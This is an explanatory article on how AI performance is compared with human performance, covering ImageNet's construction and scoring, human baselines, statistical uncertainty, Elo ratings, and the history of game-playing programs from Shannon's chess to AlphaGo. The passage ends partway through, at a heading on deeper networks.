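# ImageNet, Go and the Measurement of AI Against Human Performance

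## What it means for a machine to do better than people

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long measured programs by comparing their results with people's, and two such comparisons from the 2010s became landmarks of the field. The first involved the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in naming what a photograph shows. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), from a team at Microsoft Research, reported a top-5 error of 4.94% for its image classifier, compared with a published figure of 5.1% for a person. Top-5 error is the share of photographs whose listed label is not among five guesses. A year later AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in a match of the board game Go. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), by DeepMind's co-founder, calls AlphaGo the first program to defeat a world champion at the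 game.

People often call both the ImageNet and Go results superhuman. Used carefully, the word means better than a stated human reference, on a stated task and by a stated measure, and it implies nothing beyond that task. Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their ImageNet result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, since programs still made obvious errors on everyday objects that any person would recognise.

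The two results also come from different kinds of test. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) sorts tests of a program's behaviour into three groups. In one, human judges compare the program with a person, as in Alan Turing's imitation game. ImageNet belongs to another group, the "problem benchmark", which is a collection of problems on which the program earns a score. AlphaGo's matches belong to the remaining group, "peer confrontation", in which the program plays against an opponent. ImageNet scores depend on an answer key that people wrote, while the rules of Go decide who has won a match.

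### What a score against an answer key can show

A benchmark is a fixed task with a fixed way of scoring, which researchers use to compare systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives a widely used definition, in which a dataset and a metric become a benchmark only when a community of researchers adopts them as its shared way of comparing methods. The metric is the rule that turns many individual successes and failures into one number.

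The data come in at least two parts. A program learns from the training data, and researchers then measure it on test data, which *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines as a separate dataset for judging performance on new cases. Without this separation, a program could score well by recalling answers it had already seen. Hernández-Orallo describes an extreme case of this, the "big switch", in which a program only recognises which problem it faces and returns a solution its makers stored beforehand. The 2012 ImageNet data, which He and colleagues used, had about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images for checking work in progress, and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so a team had to send its program's answers to a server to learn the score.

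Those labels are the answer key, which researchers often call ground truth. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) that the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, then paid workers on an online marketplace to check what each one showed. In the classification task, only one of 1,000 possible labels counts as right for each photograph.

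Strictly, the score measures agreement with that key. Suppose a test has 1,000 pictures and the key is wrong on 30 of them. A program that named every object correctly would score 97%. A program that scored 99% would disagree with the key on only 10 pictures, so it must have reproduced at least 20 of the 30 mistakes. This can happen because the same kind of workers labelled the training pictures, and a program can learn their habits along with the objects. So in this example, a score above 97% is no longer simply a measure of how well the program names objects. Bad labels matter much less for scores well below that level, because 30 of them cannot account for a rise from 70% to 90%.

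A defensible label can also leave out other good answers. The classifier of He and colleagues had a 36% error rate on "restaurant", one of its three worst categories. For one photograph with that label, its five guesses were goblet, plate, candle, red wine and dining table. The photograph may well have contained all five, but the metric counts the answer as an error because none of them matches the label.

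The difficulty grows with the skill needed to make the answer key. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) gives the example of programs that look for breast cancer in mammograms, for which only experts can prepare the test data. If a program became better than those experts, they could not tell its mistakes from the cases where it was right and they were wrong, because both would disagree with the key. Some keys avoid this problem by using later evidence, such as a biopsy that shows what a shadow on a scan was. Without such evidence, a key made by people cannot show that a program performs much better than they do.

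### What a game result can show

Human judgment doesn't limit how well a program can score in a game, because the rules determine the winner and nobody has to understand the moves. Hassabis recalls that professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game of its match was a mistake, but that it later proved decisive. If the test had been for experts to mark each move right or wrong, AlphaGo might have lost credit for it.

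The weakness of a match is that its result is relative to the opponents, as Hernández-Orallo points out. If two tournaments have different entrants, we can infer little about which winner is stronger, and developers who know the opponent in advance can prepare their program for that opponent alone. Burden asks what we should think of a chess program that could defeat a world champion and still lose to an amateur. We can normally expect a person who beats the champion to beat amateurs too, but for a program we have to test that assumption.

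Players deal with the first of these problems, the comparison across tournaments, by means of ratings. The best-known system is the work of Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, who designed it for American chess players. Every player has a number, and the difference between two numbers gives the expected result of a game between them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player) / 400))

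A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. The expected score is therefore the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw, and for two equal players it is 0.5. If a player is rated 100 points above the opponent, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, the expected score is 1/1.56, or 0.64, so the stronger player should score about 64 points in 100 games. With a lead of 400 rating points, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, about 0.91, which is ten points for every one the opponent scores.

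After each game, a player who did better than the formula predicted gains points in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted results, and the opponent loses points. Over many games, the ratings settle at values whose predictions roughly match the results.

The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings. Adding 500 to every rating in a pool would change no prediction, so a rating of 3,000 means nothing by itself, and ratings from two pools whose players never meet cannot be compared. If programs play only other programs, their ratings measure only their strength relative to each other. Comparing them with humans requires some games between programs and humans.

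The formula also assumes that a single number can describe each player's strength, which Burden's example puts in doubt. Suppose a program is rated 400 points above a champion, who is rated 1,000 points above an amateur. The formula predicts that the amateur will score only about three points in 10,000 games against the program. If the amateur has found a way to beat the program regularly, no choice of three ratings will fit all the results. Ratings summarize results well when players' strength falls on a single scale, but they are a poor guide to how a player will do against an unusual kind of opponent.

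### Which people the machine is better than

Comparing a machine's benchmark score or rating with human performance requires a human baseline, which is the measured score of a specified group of people on the same task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, adds that the people and the machine should have the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, requires developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them, so that readers can judge the baseline.

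"Better than humans" can refer to very different humans. Burden lists four readings of "super-human": better than the average person, the average expert, any single person, or all of humanity working together. Published comparisons use many different points along that range.

The average person is a natural reference for abilities that everybody has. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school and reporting what percentage of them it outperforms. This reference is nearly worthless for special skills. Most adults have never played Go, so a program that knew little more than the rules would beat the median adult. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) therefore count percentiles only among adults who have the relevant skill. "The median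 human" at Go can mean the median adult or the median Go player, who differ greatly in skill.

A trained person is someone whom the researchers have prepared for the test itself. The 5.1% on ImageNet is the score of one such person, an annotator who had practised on the validation images. How much preparation counts as training varies a great deal, and a weak human baseline is easy to beat. On the usual scale for Atari video games, a random player scores 0% and a human baseline player scores 100%. The learning program Rainbow had a median of 200% across the games. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) puts the human world records on the same scale, and their median is about 4,400%, more than twenty times Rainbow's. The baseline player was closer to a beginner than to a record holder, so Rainbow's score, though correct, did not mean that the program outplayed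 the best people.

The best expert is a much stronger reference, but it is hard to measure. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, at least two experienced researchers attempt each task under the same limits on time and computing, and the better attempt becomes the expert baseline. This baseline can be stronger than any one of the researchers, because the best attempts on different tasks may come from different people. But it also depends on how many experts the testers could afford, since the best of two attempts is usually worse than the best of twenty. Burnell and colleagues add that the uncertainty in the maximum of a sample is difficult to estimate.

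A group of experts can do better than its best member by voting or dividing the work. The definition of superintelligence in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) requires a system to surpass such groups, which it calls "expert ensembles", in every family of tasks, by a statistically significant margin and under identical constraints.

A perfect score is different from the best human performance, though the two are sometimes treated as the same. On a benchmark, a perfect score means matching the answer key everywhere, including its errors, so a careful person may score lower because the key is wrong. In a game, the equivalent is play that no opponent can improve on. Researchers have worked out such play for draughts, but nobody has done so for Go on the full board, which has some 10^170 possible positions. A Go program can therefore be stronger than every person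 and still be far from perfect.

Writers also define "superhuman" differently. Hernández-Orallo reports a scale on which "super-human" means better than most people, "strong super-human" means better than all of them, and "optimal" ranks above both. Morris and colleagues reserve "superhuman" for systems that outperform 100% of humans. They put AlphaZero in this top class and its predecessor AlphaGo one level lower, among systems at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. AlphaGo is therefore superhuman on the first scale and just short of it on the second because the definitions differ, not because of any disagreement about how it played.

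### How much of a difference is chance

Even when the people and the task are settled, a score depends on which items happened to be in the test, and a confidence interval expresses how much. For an error rate p measured on n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below p to 1.96 above it. If one repeatedly drew new sets of items and computed the interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error rate.

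If a person labels 100 photographs and gets 10 wrong, the standard error of their error rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 10% plus or minus 5.9 points, or about 4% to 16%. With four times as many photographs and the same error rate, the interval would be half as wide, from about 7% to 13%.

Suppose a machine makes 6% errors on another 100 photographs of the same kind, 4 points below the person's 10%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 3.8 points. The gap would have to be 1.96 times that, about 7.5 points, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Testing the machine on 10,000 photographs would only lower the required gap to 5.9 points, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the person's 100. Human answers take longer and cost more to collect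 than machine answers, so in practice the human side usually limits what a comparison can show.

The interval also omits variation between people, because it accounts only for chance in the selection of photographs. If only one person took the test, testing them on more photographs would not show how a second person would have done.

The same arithmetic works for matches. If a program wins 60 of 100 games, with no draws, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate is about 50% to 70%. Under the Elo formula, that range corresponds to a rating lead of 3 to 144 points.

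A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems from one another. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, apply the term when the top systems' scores differ by no more than chance would explain and are also close to the highest level anyone has observed. By their measure, which widens the margin for large tests, nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated. They deliberately leave human scores out of the definition. If people score 80% on a large test and three programs score 84%, 90% and 96%, all three programs have beaten people, and the test still ranks them clearly. On ImageNet, programs passed the human score before the benchmark saturated. One beat the published human figure in 2015, when rival programs' scores were still well apart, and by 2026 most new models were close to the benchmark's ceiling, according to Akhtar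 and colleagues.

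## Board games before AlphaGo, 1950 to 2015

Researchers were comparing machines with people at board games long before AlphaGo. The mathematician Claude Shannon explained why in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). The rules of chess define legal moves and winning exactly, and the game is neither trivial nor too hard for a machine to play well. People also generally believed that playing it well required thinking. Shannon therefore argued that a good chess machine would force us either to admit that a machine can think or to narrow what we mean by thinking. Chess also had ranked players, so programmers could find human opponents of known strength, up to the world champion. By 1995, as Tesauro noted in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, researchers widely regarded complex board games as an ideal testing ground for AI.

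### How a chess program chooses a move

Chess has no hidden information and, once the players have drawn colours, no element of chance. Every position is therefore a win for one side or a draw if both sides play perfectly. In principle a program could find out which by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities and a 40-move game about 10^120. A machine that checked a million lines of play per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

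Shannon's solution was to have the program look only a few moves ahead and estimate the value of each position where it stops. The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. Shannon's example gives White 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The king counts 200 points, so that no other gain can make up for losing it. The formula then takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracts the same total for Black.

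The program then works backwards from these numbers using a procedure called minimax. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine final positions. The program assumes that Black will pick the reply with the lowest number. In Shannon's example the lowest numbers after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first of the three. Another move might lead to a higher number, but only if Black replied badly. To look further ahead, the program repeats these steps, taking the lowest number at Black's turns and the highest at White's, until it gets back to the present position.

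Later programs skip much of this work. In the example, the program has already scored the first move at +1. Once it finds a reply to the second move that leaves White at −7, it can drop that move without examining Black's other replies, which could only lower the move's value further. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same value as the full search. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, the number of choices it has to consider per half-move (a move by one player) falls to roughly its square root, so thirty choices take about as much work as five or six.

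An evaluation function works only in quiet positions. If the search stops just after White has taken a queen and just before Black takes one back, the formula puts White nine points ahead, although the exchange is equal. Shannon therefore wanted programs to follow captures and checks to their end, and to spend most of their time on a few promising lines, as masters do. But he thought programs should calculate far more than a person does, because computers were fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns.

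### Checkers, Othello and backgammon

Checkers, or draughts, was the first game in which a program won a human world championship (Schaeffer, 2019). A team led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta built the program, Chinook, which combined a deep search with a database of the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left. Its opponent, Marion Tinsley, had lost five games between 1950 and 1992. Tinsley won their 1992 match in London with four wins, two losses and 33 draws. At the rematch in Boston in August 1994, he withdrew through illness after six draws, and the title passed to Chinook. In *World Checkers Champion*, Schaeffer calls the victory bittersweet.

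Chinook had therefore become champion without beating the reigning champion in a match. Its next opponent, Don Lafferty, drew a 20-game match with it, then lost another in January 1995 in which Chinook won one game and the other 31 were drawn. One decisive game in 32 is weak evidence of which player is stronger. Chinook's wider record is better evidence, because it lost only one of the 152 games it played against masters and grandmasters in 1994 and 1995.

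*A Checkered Career* (Belsky, 1992) reported Schaeffer's prediction that within the decade a computer would know the outcome of a checkers game before it began, but his team did not achieve this until 2007. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, against at least 10^40 for chess, according to ChessBase's *Perfection in checkers*. Without examining every position, Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play by both sides gives a draw. They computed the exact result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until enough lines reached those positions to complete the proof. A program that follows the proof cannot lose, which no number of matches could have established.

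The result in Othello was much more one-sided. Players place discs on a board and turn over any enemy discs trapped between their own. In August 1997 the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, played Michael Buro's program Logistello in Princeton and lost all six games. If the two had been equally strong, the program would have won 6–0 in at most one match in 64. Murakami could also study hundreds of the program's earlier games. Logistello ran on an ordinary PC and examined about 160,000 positions a second, according to the organisers' *Frequently asked questions about the match*. That was enough because an Othello player has only about ten legal moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess.

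Othello is also unusually hard for people. Murakami explains in *Othello* (2000) that a single move can turn over as many as 18 discs, so players struggle to picture the board several moves later, and that they often miss the best move with only five squares left. Logistello checked every line to a depth of 14 half-moves, and with 24 squares empty it could work out the rest of the game exactly within six minutes.

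Dice make backgammon results harder to interpret. In July 1979, 15 years before Chinook's title, Hans Berliner's program BKG 9.8 beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in an exhibition match in Monte Carlo. Bishop's *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ* reports that Berliner, an intermediate player, said afterwards that the dice had favoured the program and that he was still slightly better than it was. The program was probably weaker than many club players.

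TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by IBM's Gerald Tesauro, learned its evaluation function by playing against itself. An early version played 300,000 of these games, according to Backgammon Galore's *Backgammon Books*. Tesauro tested successive versions in long sessions against experts. An encyclopedia entry, *TD-Gammon*, lists a loss of 13 points over 51 games for the 1991 version and of 7 points over 38 games for the 1992 version. The 1993 version lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. The trend is clear, but either side could have been the stronger player in the last session. If single games have a standard deviation of 3 points, the total over 40 games has a standard deviation of 3 × √40, or about 19 points.

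### Deep Blue against Kasparov

The most famous of these contests was in chess, between IBM's Deep Blue and the world champion, Garry Kasparov. They first played a six-game match in Philadelphia in February 1996. Deep Blue won the opening game, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. Kasparov then won three games and drew two to win the match 4–2.

For the rematch in New York in May 1997, IBM roughly doubled Deep Blue's speed to about 200 million positions a second and hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work full-time on its chess knowledge. Schaeffer and Plaat go through the games one by one in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997). Kasparov won the first, lost the second and drew the next three, then made a well-known opening mistake in the sixth and resigned after 19 moves. Deep Blue won the match 3.5 to 2.5. Analysts soon found that Kasparov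 had resigned the second game in a drawn position, and that playing on correctly would have tied the match 3 to 3.

Six games were far too few to settle whether Deep Blue or Kasparov was stronger. If two equal players drew half their games, as these two did in New York, each would have a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. Deep Blue scored 3.5 points, or 58% of the total, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 31% to 86%. In Elo terms, the machine could have been anywhere from 140 points weaker than Kasparov to 310 points stronger. Distinguishing a true 58% from an even 50% would have taken about 70 games. The match did rule out a large gap in Kasparov's favour, since a machine 400 points weaker would score at least 3.5 points in fewer than one in a thousand matches.

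Even this calculation assumes that one game does not affect the next, but Kasparov said that the second game spoiled his concentration for the rest of the match. He also had almost no recent Deep Blue games to study, and IBM was both his opponent and the event's sponsor. Schaeffer and Plaat concluded that the match did not yet show that the machine was better than the best human players. They thought Kasparov had played the better chess but wasted his chances, and that a grandmaster with a different style, such as Anatoly Karpov, might have given Deep Blue trouble.

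IBM never agreed to another match, so further evidence had to come from other programs. In 2005, Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, by 5.5 to 0.5. A year later, Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik by 4 to 2.

Observers in 1997 disagreed about why Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov. Yasser Seirawan, a grandmaster who commented on the match, credited brute calculation. In the same pair of articles, *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), the AI pioneer Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata credited chess knowledge. They estimated that each extra half-move of search multiplied Deep Blue's work by four or five. Doubling its speed therefore added only about half of one half-move, too little to explain how much better it played than in 1996. Their arithmetic is persuasive, but IBM had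 published too little about the machine for outsiders to check their explanation.

Commentators also disagreed about whether Deep Blue was intelligent. IBM's own web pages said that it did not use artificial intelligence. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, called that claim inaccurate and harmful to the field. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, thought the machine too narrow to be called intelligent, since it could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. But he rejected the common argument that it could not be intelligent because it only searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that people are unaware of most of what their own brains do. His point holds up well, because how a machine finds its moves is a separate question from how many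 different things it can do, and the match tested only chess.

### Why the same method failed in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones do not move once placed, but a player can capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them completely. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Before the 1997 rematch, DeCoste wrote in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies* (1997) that many games researchers had already turned to Go because it seemed certain to be too complex for brute force.

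Go was difficult for computers partly because of the number of possible positions. A Go player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position. Counting both players' moves, a game usually lasts 150 moves or more, compared with about 80 in chess. Looking four half-moves ahead without pruning means examining about 1.5 million positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions in three minutes, which, with ideal pruning, is enough to look about 14 half-moves ahead in chess but only about nine in Go.

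The lack of a good evaluation function was probably the bigger obstacle. A chess program can add up the values of the pieces and get a fair idea of who is winning. In Go every stone is the same, and its value depends on whether its group will survive, which may take dozens of moves to settle and may depend on a stone at the far side of the board. There are few quiet positions in which a program can safely stop and count. Programs built on the chess model were also weak on the small 9 × 9 board that Go players sometimes use, where the number of legal moves is much closer to that of chess. In the early 1990s researchers tried TD-Gammon's self-play training on the small board, but the resulting network could beat a commercial program only when that program was set to a low level.

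### Monte Carlo tree search

The breakthrough was a method that needs no evaluation function. To judge a position, the program plays the game to the end with more or less random moves, which is called a playout, and records who wins. One playout is almost worthless, but the share of wins over thousands gives a useful estimate. Programmers had tried this in the 1990s. In 2006 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, combined playouts with a growing tree of moves and named the result Monte Carlo tree search. The same year, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule for deciding which moves to explore.

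Each round of the search has four steps. The program follows the most promising moves through the tree it has built so far, adds a new position at the end, and runs a playout from there. Then it records the win or loss at every position along the path. To decide which move is most promising, Kocsis and Szepesvári's rule gives each one a score:

score = w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of playouts that began with the move, w is how many of them the program won, N is the number of playouts for all the moves, and c is a constant that the programmer chooses. The first term is larger for moves that have won more often, and the second is larger for moves that the program has hardly tried. Suppose c is 1, move A has won 60 of 100 playouts, and move B has won 5 of 10. A scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82 and B scores 0.50 + 0.69 = 1.19, so the program tries B next. If B still wins only half its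 playouts after 100 tries, its score falls to 0.73, below A's 0.83, and the program goes back to A. The program therefore searches deeply where moves look good and spends little time on the rest.

### Handicap stones and the forecasts

Go programs were still much too weak to play professionals on equal terms, and a series of straight losses would have shown very little about the size of the gap. Under the Elo formula, a player 800 points behind should score about 1% and a player 1,000 points behind about 0.3%. Telling these apart would take many hundreds of games. Go's traditional handicap system avoids this problem by letting the weaker player put several stones on the board before the stronger player's first move. Among amateurs, one stone makes up for roughly one rank. The number of stones needed for an even contest therefore measures the gap, even when the weaker side would lose every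 normal game.

In 1998 Martin Müller, a strong amateur and Go programmer, gave the program Many Faces of Go a start of 29 stones and still won. Ten years later, programs with the new search began to beat professionals at much smaller handicaps:

| Date | Winning program | Professional | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan | 9 |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori | 7 |
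| March 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki | 4 |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Ishida Yoshio | 4 |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Yoda Norimoto | 4 |

These were single games on different computers against professionals of different strengths, so each number could easily be off by a stone or more. Errors of that size can't explain the fall from 29 stones to four, but they make the lack of progress after 2012 less certain. A known weakness of playouts could account for that lack of progress. They misjudged fights in which only one exact sequence of moves works, because random play seldom finds it.

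Forecasts of when a Go program would beat strong human players without a handicap varied widely. After Deep Blue's win, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer. John Tromp, a strong amateur, bet $1,000 in 1997 that no program would beat him in a match before 2011. He won the bet with a 4–0 victory at the end of 2010, then lost 3–1 to Zen in January 2012. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief designer, predicted in 2007 that a machine of world-champion strength was possible within ten years, and expected it to use brute-force search as Deep Blue had. In 2014 Coulom guessed that it would take perhaps another ten years, but said he did not like to make predictions.

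The handicap record could support very different dates for when a program would win an even game. The handicap fell by five stones from August 2008 to March 2012, and a straight line through those two results reaches zero in early 2015. But it did not change across the three results from 2012 to 2014, which made Coulom's guess of ten years look reasonable. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a handicap less than two years after that guess.

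## ImageNet and the fall in error rates, 2009 to 2014

A test of object recognition needs pictures that people have labelled, and until the late 2000s collections of these were fairly small. PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest that began in 2005, covered 20 kinds of object and had about 20,000 images in 2010. A team at Princeton University presented ImageNet in 2009, with 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. By August 2014 it had 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories.

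### Building ImageNet

ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning and arranges the groups from general to specific. One branch runs from mammal through carnivore and dog down to husky. WordNet has about 80,000 groups of nouns, and *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes a plan to collect 500 to 1,000 good pictures for most of them.

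The ImageNet team searched for pictures with image search engines. Only about one result in ten matched the category, so the team needed many candidates, but each engine returned at most about a thousand images per query. The team therefore sent many queries for each category. For "whippet", they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they translated their queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had an average of more than 10,000 candidates per category.

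Paid workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk then checked the candidate images. Each worker saw the definition of one category and a set of images, and marked those that contained the object. Several workers voted on each image, and the number of votes needed depended on the category. To set that number, the team had at least ten workers vote on a sample of images and calculated the probability that an image contained the object, given each combination of votes. With two yes votes and no opposing votes, the probability was 97% for the category "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat". Workers kept voting on each remaining image until the probability passed a fixed threshold. A separate group of people checked a sample of categories and found that 99.7% of the images contained the object.

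### Checking one label and choosing among 1,000

Those workers answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a photograph contains a Burmese cat. A program that takes the ImageNet test has the harder task of working out which of 1,000 labels the photograph carries. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) explain in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the search query supplied the label, and the workers could only accept or reject it, without knowing what the other categories were. If a search for "Norfolk terrier" returned a photograph of a Norwich terrier, most workers would probably say yes, because few could tell the two breeds apart, and the photograph would enter the dataset with the wrong label.

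A correct label can be ambiguous too. A worker who says yes to "strawberry" for a picture of a strawberry and an apple would also have said yes to "apple". To find out how common this is, Tsipras and colleagues asked new annotators to label every object in 10,000 ImageNet photographs, choosing from a short list of plausible labels. They found objects from two or more categories in 2,156 photographs. In 650 of those, most annotators thought the main object was not the one in the official label.

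When a photograph showed several objects, programs matched the official label much more often than they would have by naming one of the objects at random. Photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a military uniform more prominently than the helmet, but photographs labelled "military uniform" seldom show a pickelhaube. A program can therefore improve its score by answering "pickelhaube" whenever it detects one, even where a person would name the uniform, without getting better at picking out the main object.

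The organisers of the ImageNet challenge used top-5 error, which allows a program five guesses per photograph, because a photograph can show several objects, such as a strawberry and an apple. The rule is too generous when there is only one object, since a program that cannot tell terriers apart can list five terrier breeds. Russakovsky and colleagues also scored entries on their first guess alone, and by a measure that treated confusing two dog breeds as less serious than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error.

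### The yearly challenge

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) began in 2010. It used 1,000 ImageNet categories, none of which was a subtype of another, so "dog" and "husky" could not both be included. The 1.2 million training images came directly from ImageNet. The organisers collected new photographs by the same method as ImageNet and divided them at random between the validation and test sets. The test set had 150,000 images in 2010 and 100,000 after that.

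Teams usually had about four months to train their programs and upload their guesses for the test images. The organisers published the 2010 test labels after that year's contest, but did not publish the labels for later years. Between contests the scoring server stayed open, and each team could submit up to two entries a week. The organisers had considered running every team's software themselves on unpublished images, which would have been more secure, but decided that there were too many images for this to be practical.

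The table gives the results for teams that trained only on the data provided.

| Year | Winning team | Winner's top-5 error | Runner-up's top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and university partners | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | SuperVision (University of Toronto) | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | 7.3% |

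The results from 2012 to 2014 are directly comparable, because the categories and test images stayed the same. The organisers had replaced 321 categories in 2011, dropping some such as "New Zealand beach", and another 90 in 2012 to add more breeds of dog. The resulting 120 breeds made the test unusually hard for people who are not dog experts.

### How AlexNet works

The winning programs of 2010 and 2011 worked in stages that people had largely designed by hand. They described small patches of a photograph by features such as the directions of the edges in them, and combined these descriptions into one long list of numbers. They then used the lists from the training images to learn how to tell the categories apart.

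The 2012 winner, which became known as AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky, learned its features directly from the pixels. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). AlexNet is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It has 60 million of them.

The network takes in a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a grid of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. The program places a filter over a patch of the picture, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. The total is large if the patch resembles the filter's pattern, which might be an edge at a certain angle. Repeating this across the picture, which is called convolution, produces a map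 of where the pattern occurs. The same 363 weights are used at every position, so the network does not have to learn to detect an edge separately in each part of the picture. A unit connected to every pixel would need 150,528 weights.

The network then replaces every negative total with zero and passes the maps on to the next layer, whose filters look for patterns in the maps. In this way later layers can detect combinations of edges, such as corners and textures, and then parts of objects. After some layers the network keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a map, a step called pooling, which makes the exact position of a pattern matter less. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, followed by three layers that combine information from the whole picture into 1,000 scores, one for each category. A formula called softmax turns the scores s into probabilities:

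probability of label i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_1000))

If there were only three labels, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The network's five guesses are the five labels with the highest probabilities.

The weights start as random numbers, so the first guesses are no better than chance. During training, the program takes a small batch of labelled pictures and calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the probability it assigns to the correct labels. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that raises that probability, and repeats this with other batches until it has gone through all the training images many times.

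### Why AlexNet won

Convolutional networks existed long before 2012. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) traces their standard design to LeNet-5, which Yann LeCun and others developed in the 1990s. By 2012, researchers had more labelled data, faster hardware and some new training methods.

Earlier sets of labelled images mostly had tens of thousands of pictures, far too few for a network with 60 million weights. Even ImageNet's 1.2 million labels were few for a network that size. Picking one label out of 1,000 conveys about 10 bits of information, so the labels supplied only about 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit per weight. A network with so little data per weight can overfit, meaning it memorises its training pictures and does badly on new ones.

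Krizhevsky and colleagues used two main methods to prevent overfitting. The first was to make more training pictures from the ones they had. They stored each picture at 256 × 256 pixels and trained on random 224 × 224 pieces of it and their mirror images, which gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of every picture. They also varied the colours. These versions are so alike that they help much less than 2,048 new photographs would, but they teach the network that a shifted or mirrored dog is still a dog. The second method, dropout, set a random half of the outputs in two of the last layers to zero at each training step, so that no unit could depend on the presence of any other. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted badly.

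Training the network required an enormous number of multiplications. Graphics processors, developed for video games, can do many of them at once, and two graphics cards trained the network in five to six days. Replacing negative totals with zero also sped up training. In a test, a smaller network using this rule reached the same training error six times faster than one using the S-shaped function that was then standard.

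The paper's abstract compares AlexNet's 15.3% error with the runner-up's 26.2%, but the 15.3% entry had used extra ImageNet pictures for training and the runner-up had not. Without them, AlexNet's error was 16.4%, still almost ten points lower. AlexNet also did better on the 2010 test images, with a top-5 error of 17.0% compared with 25.7% for the best earlier method. The older approach had stopped improving in the contest, since the 2012 runner-up did no better than the 2011 winner, though the added dog breeds may have made the 2012 test harder.

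### Deeper networks

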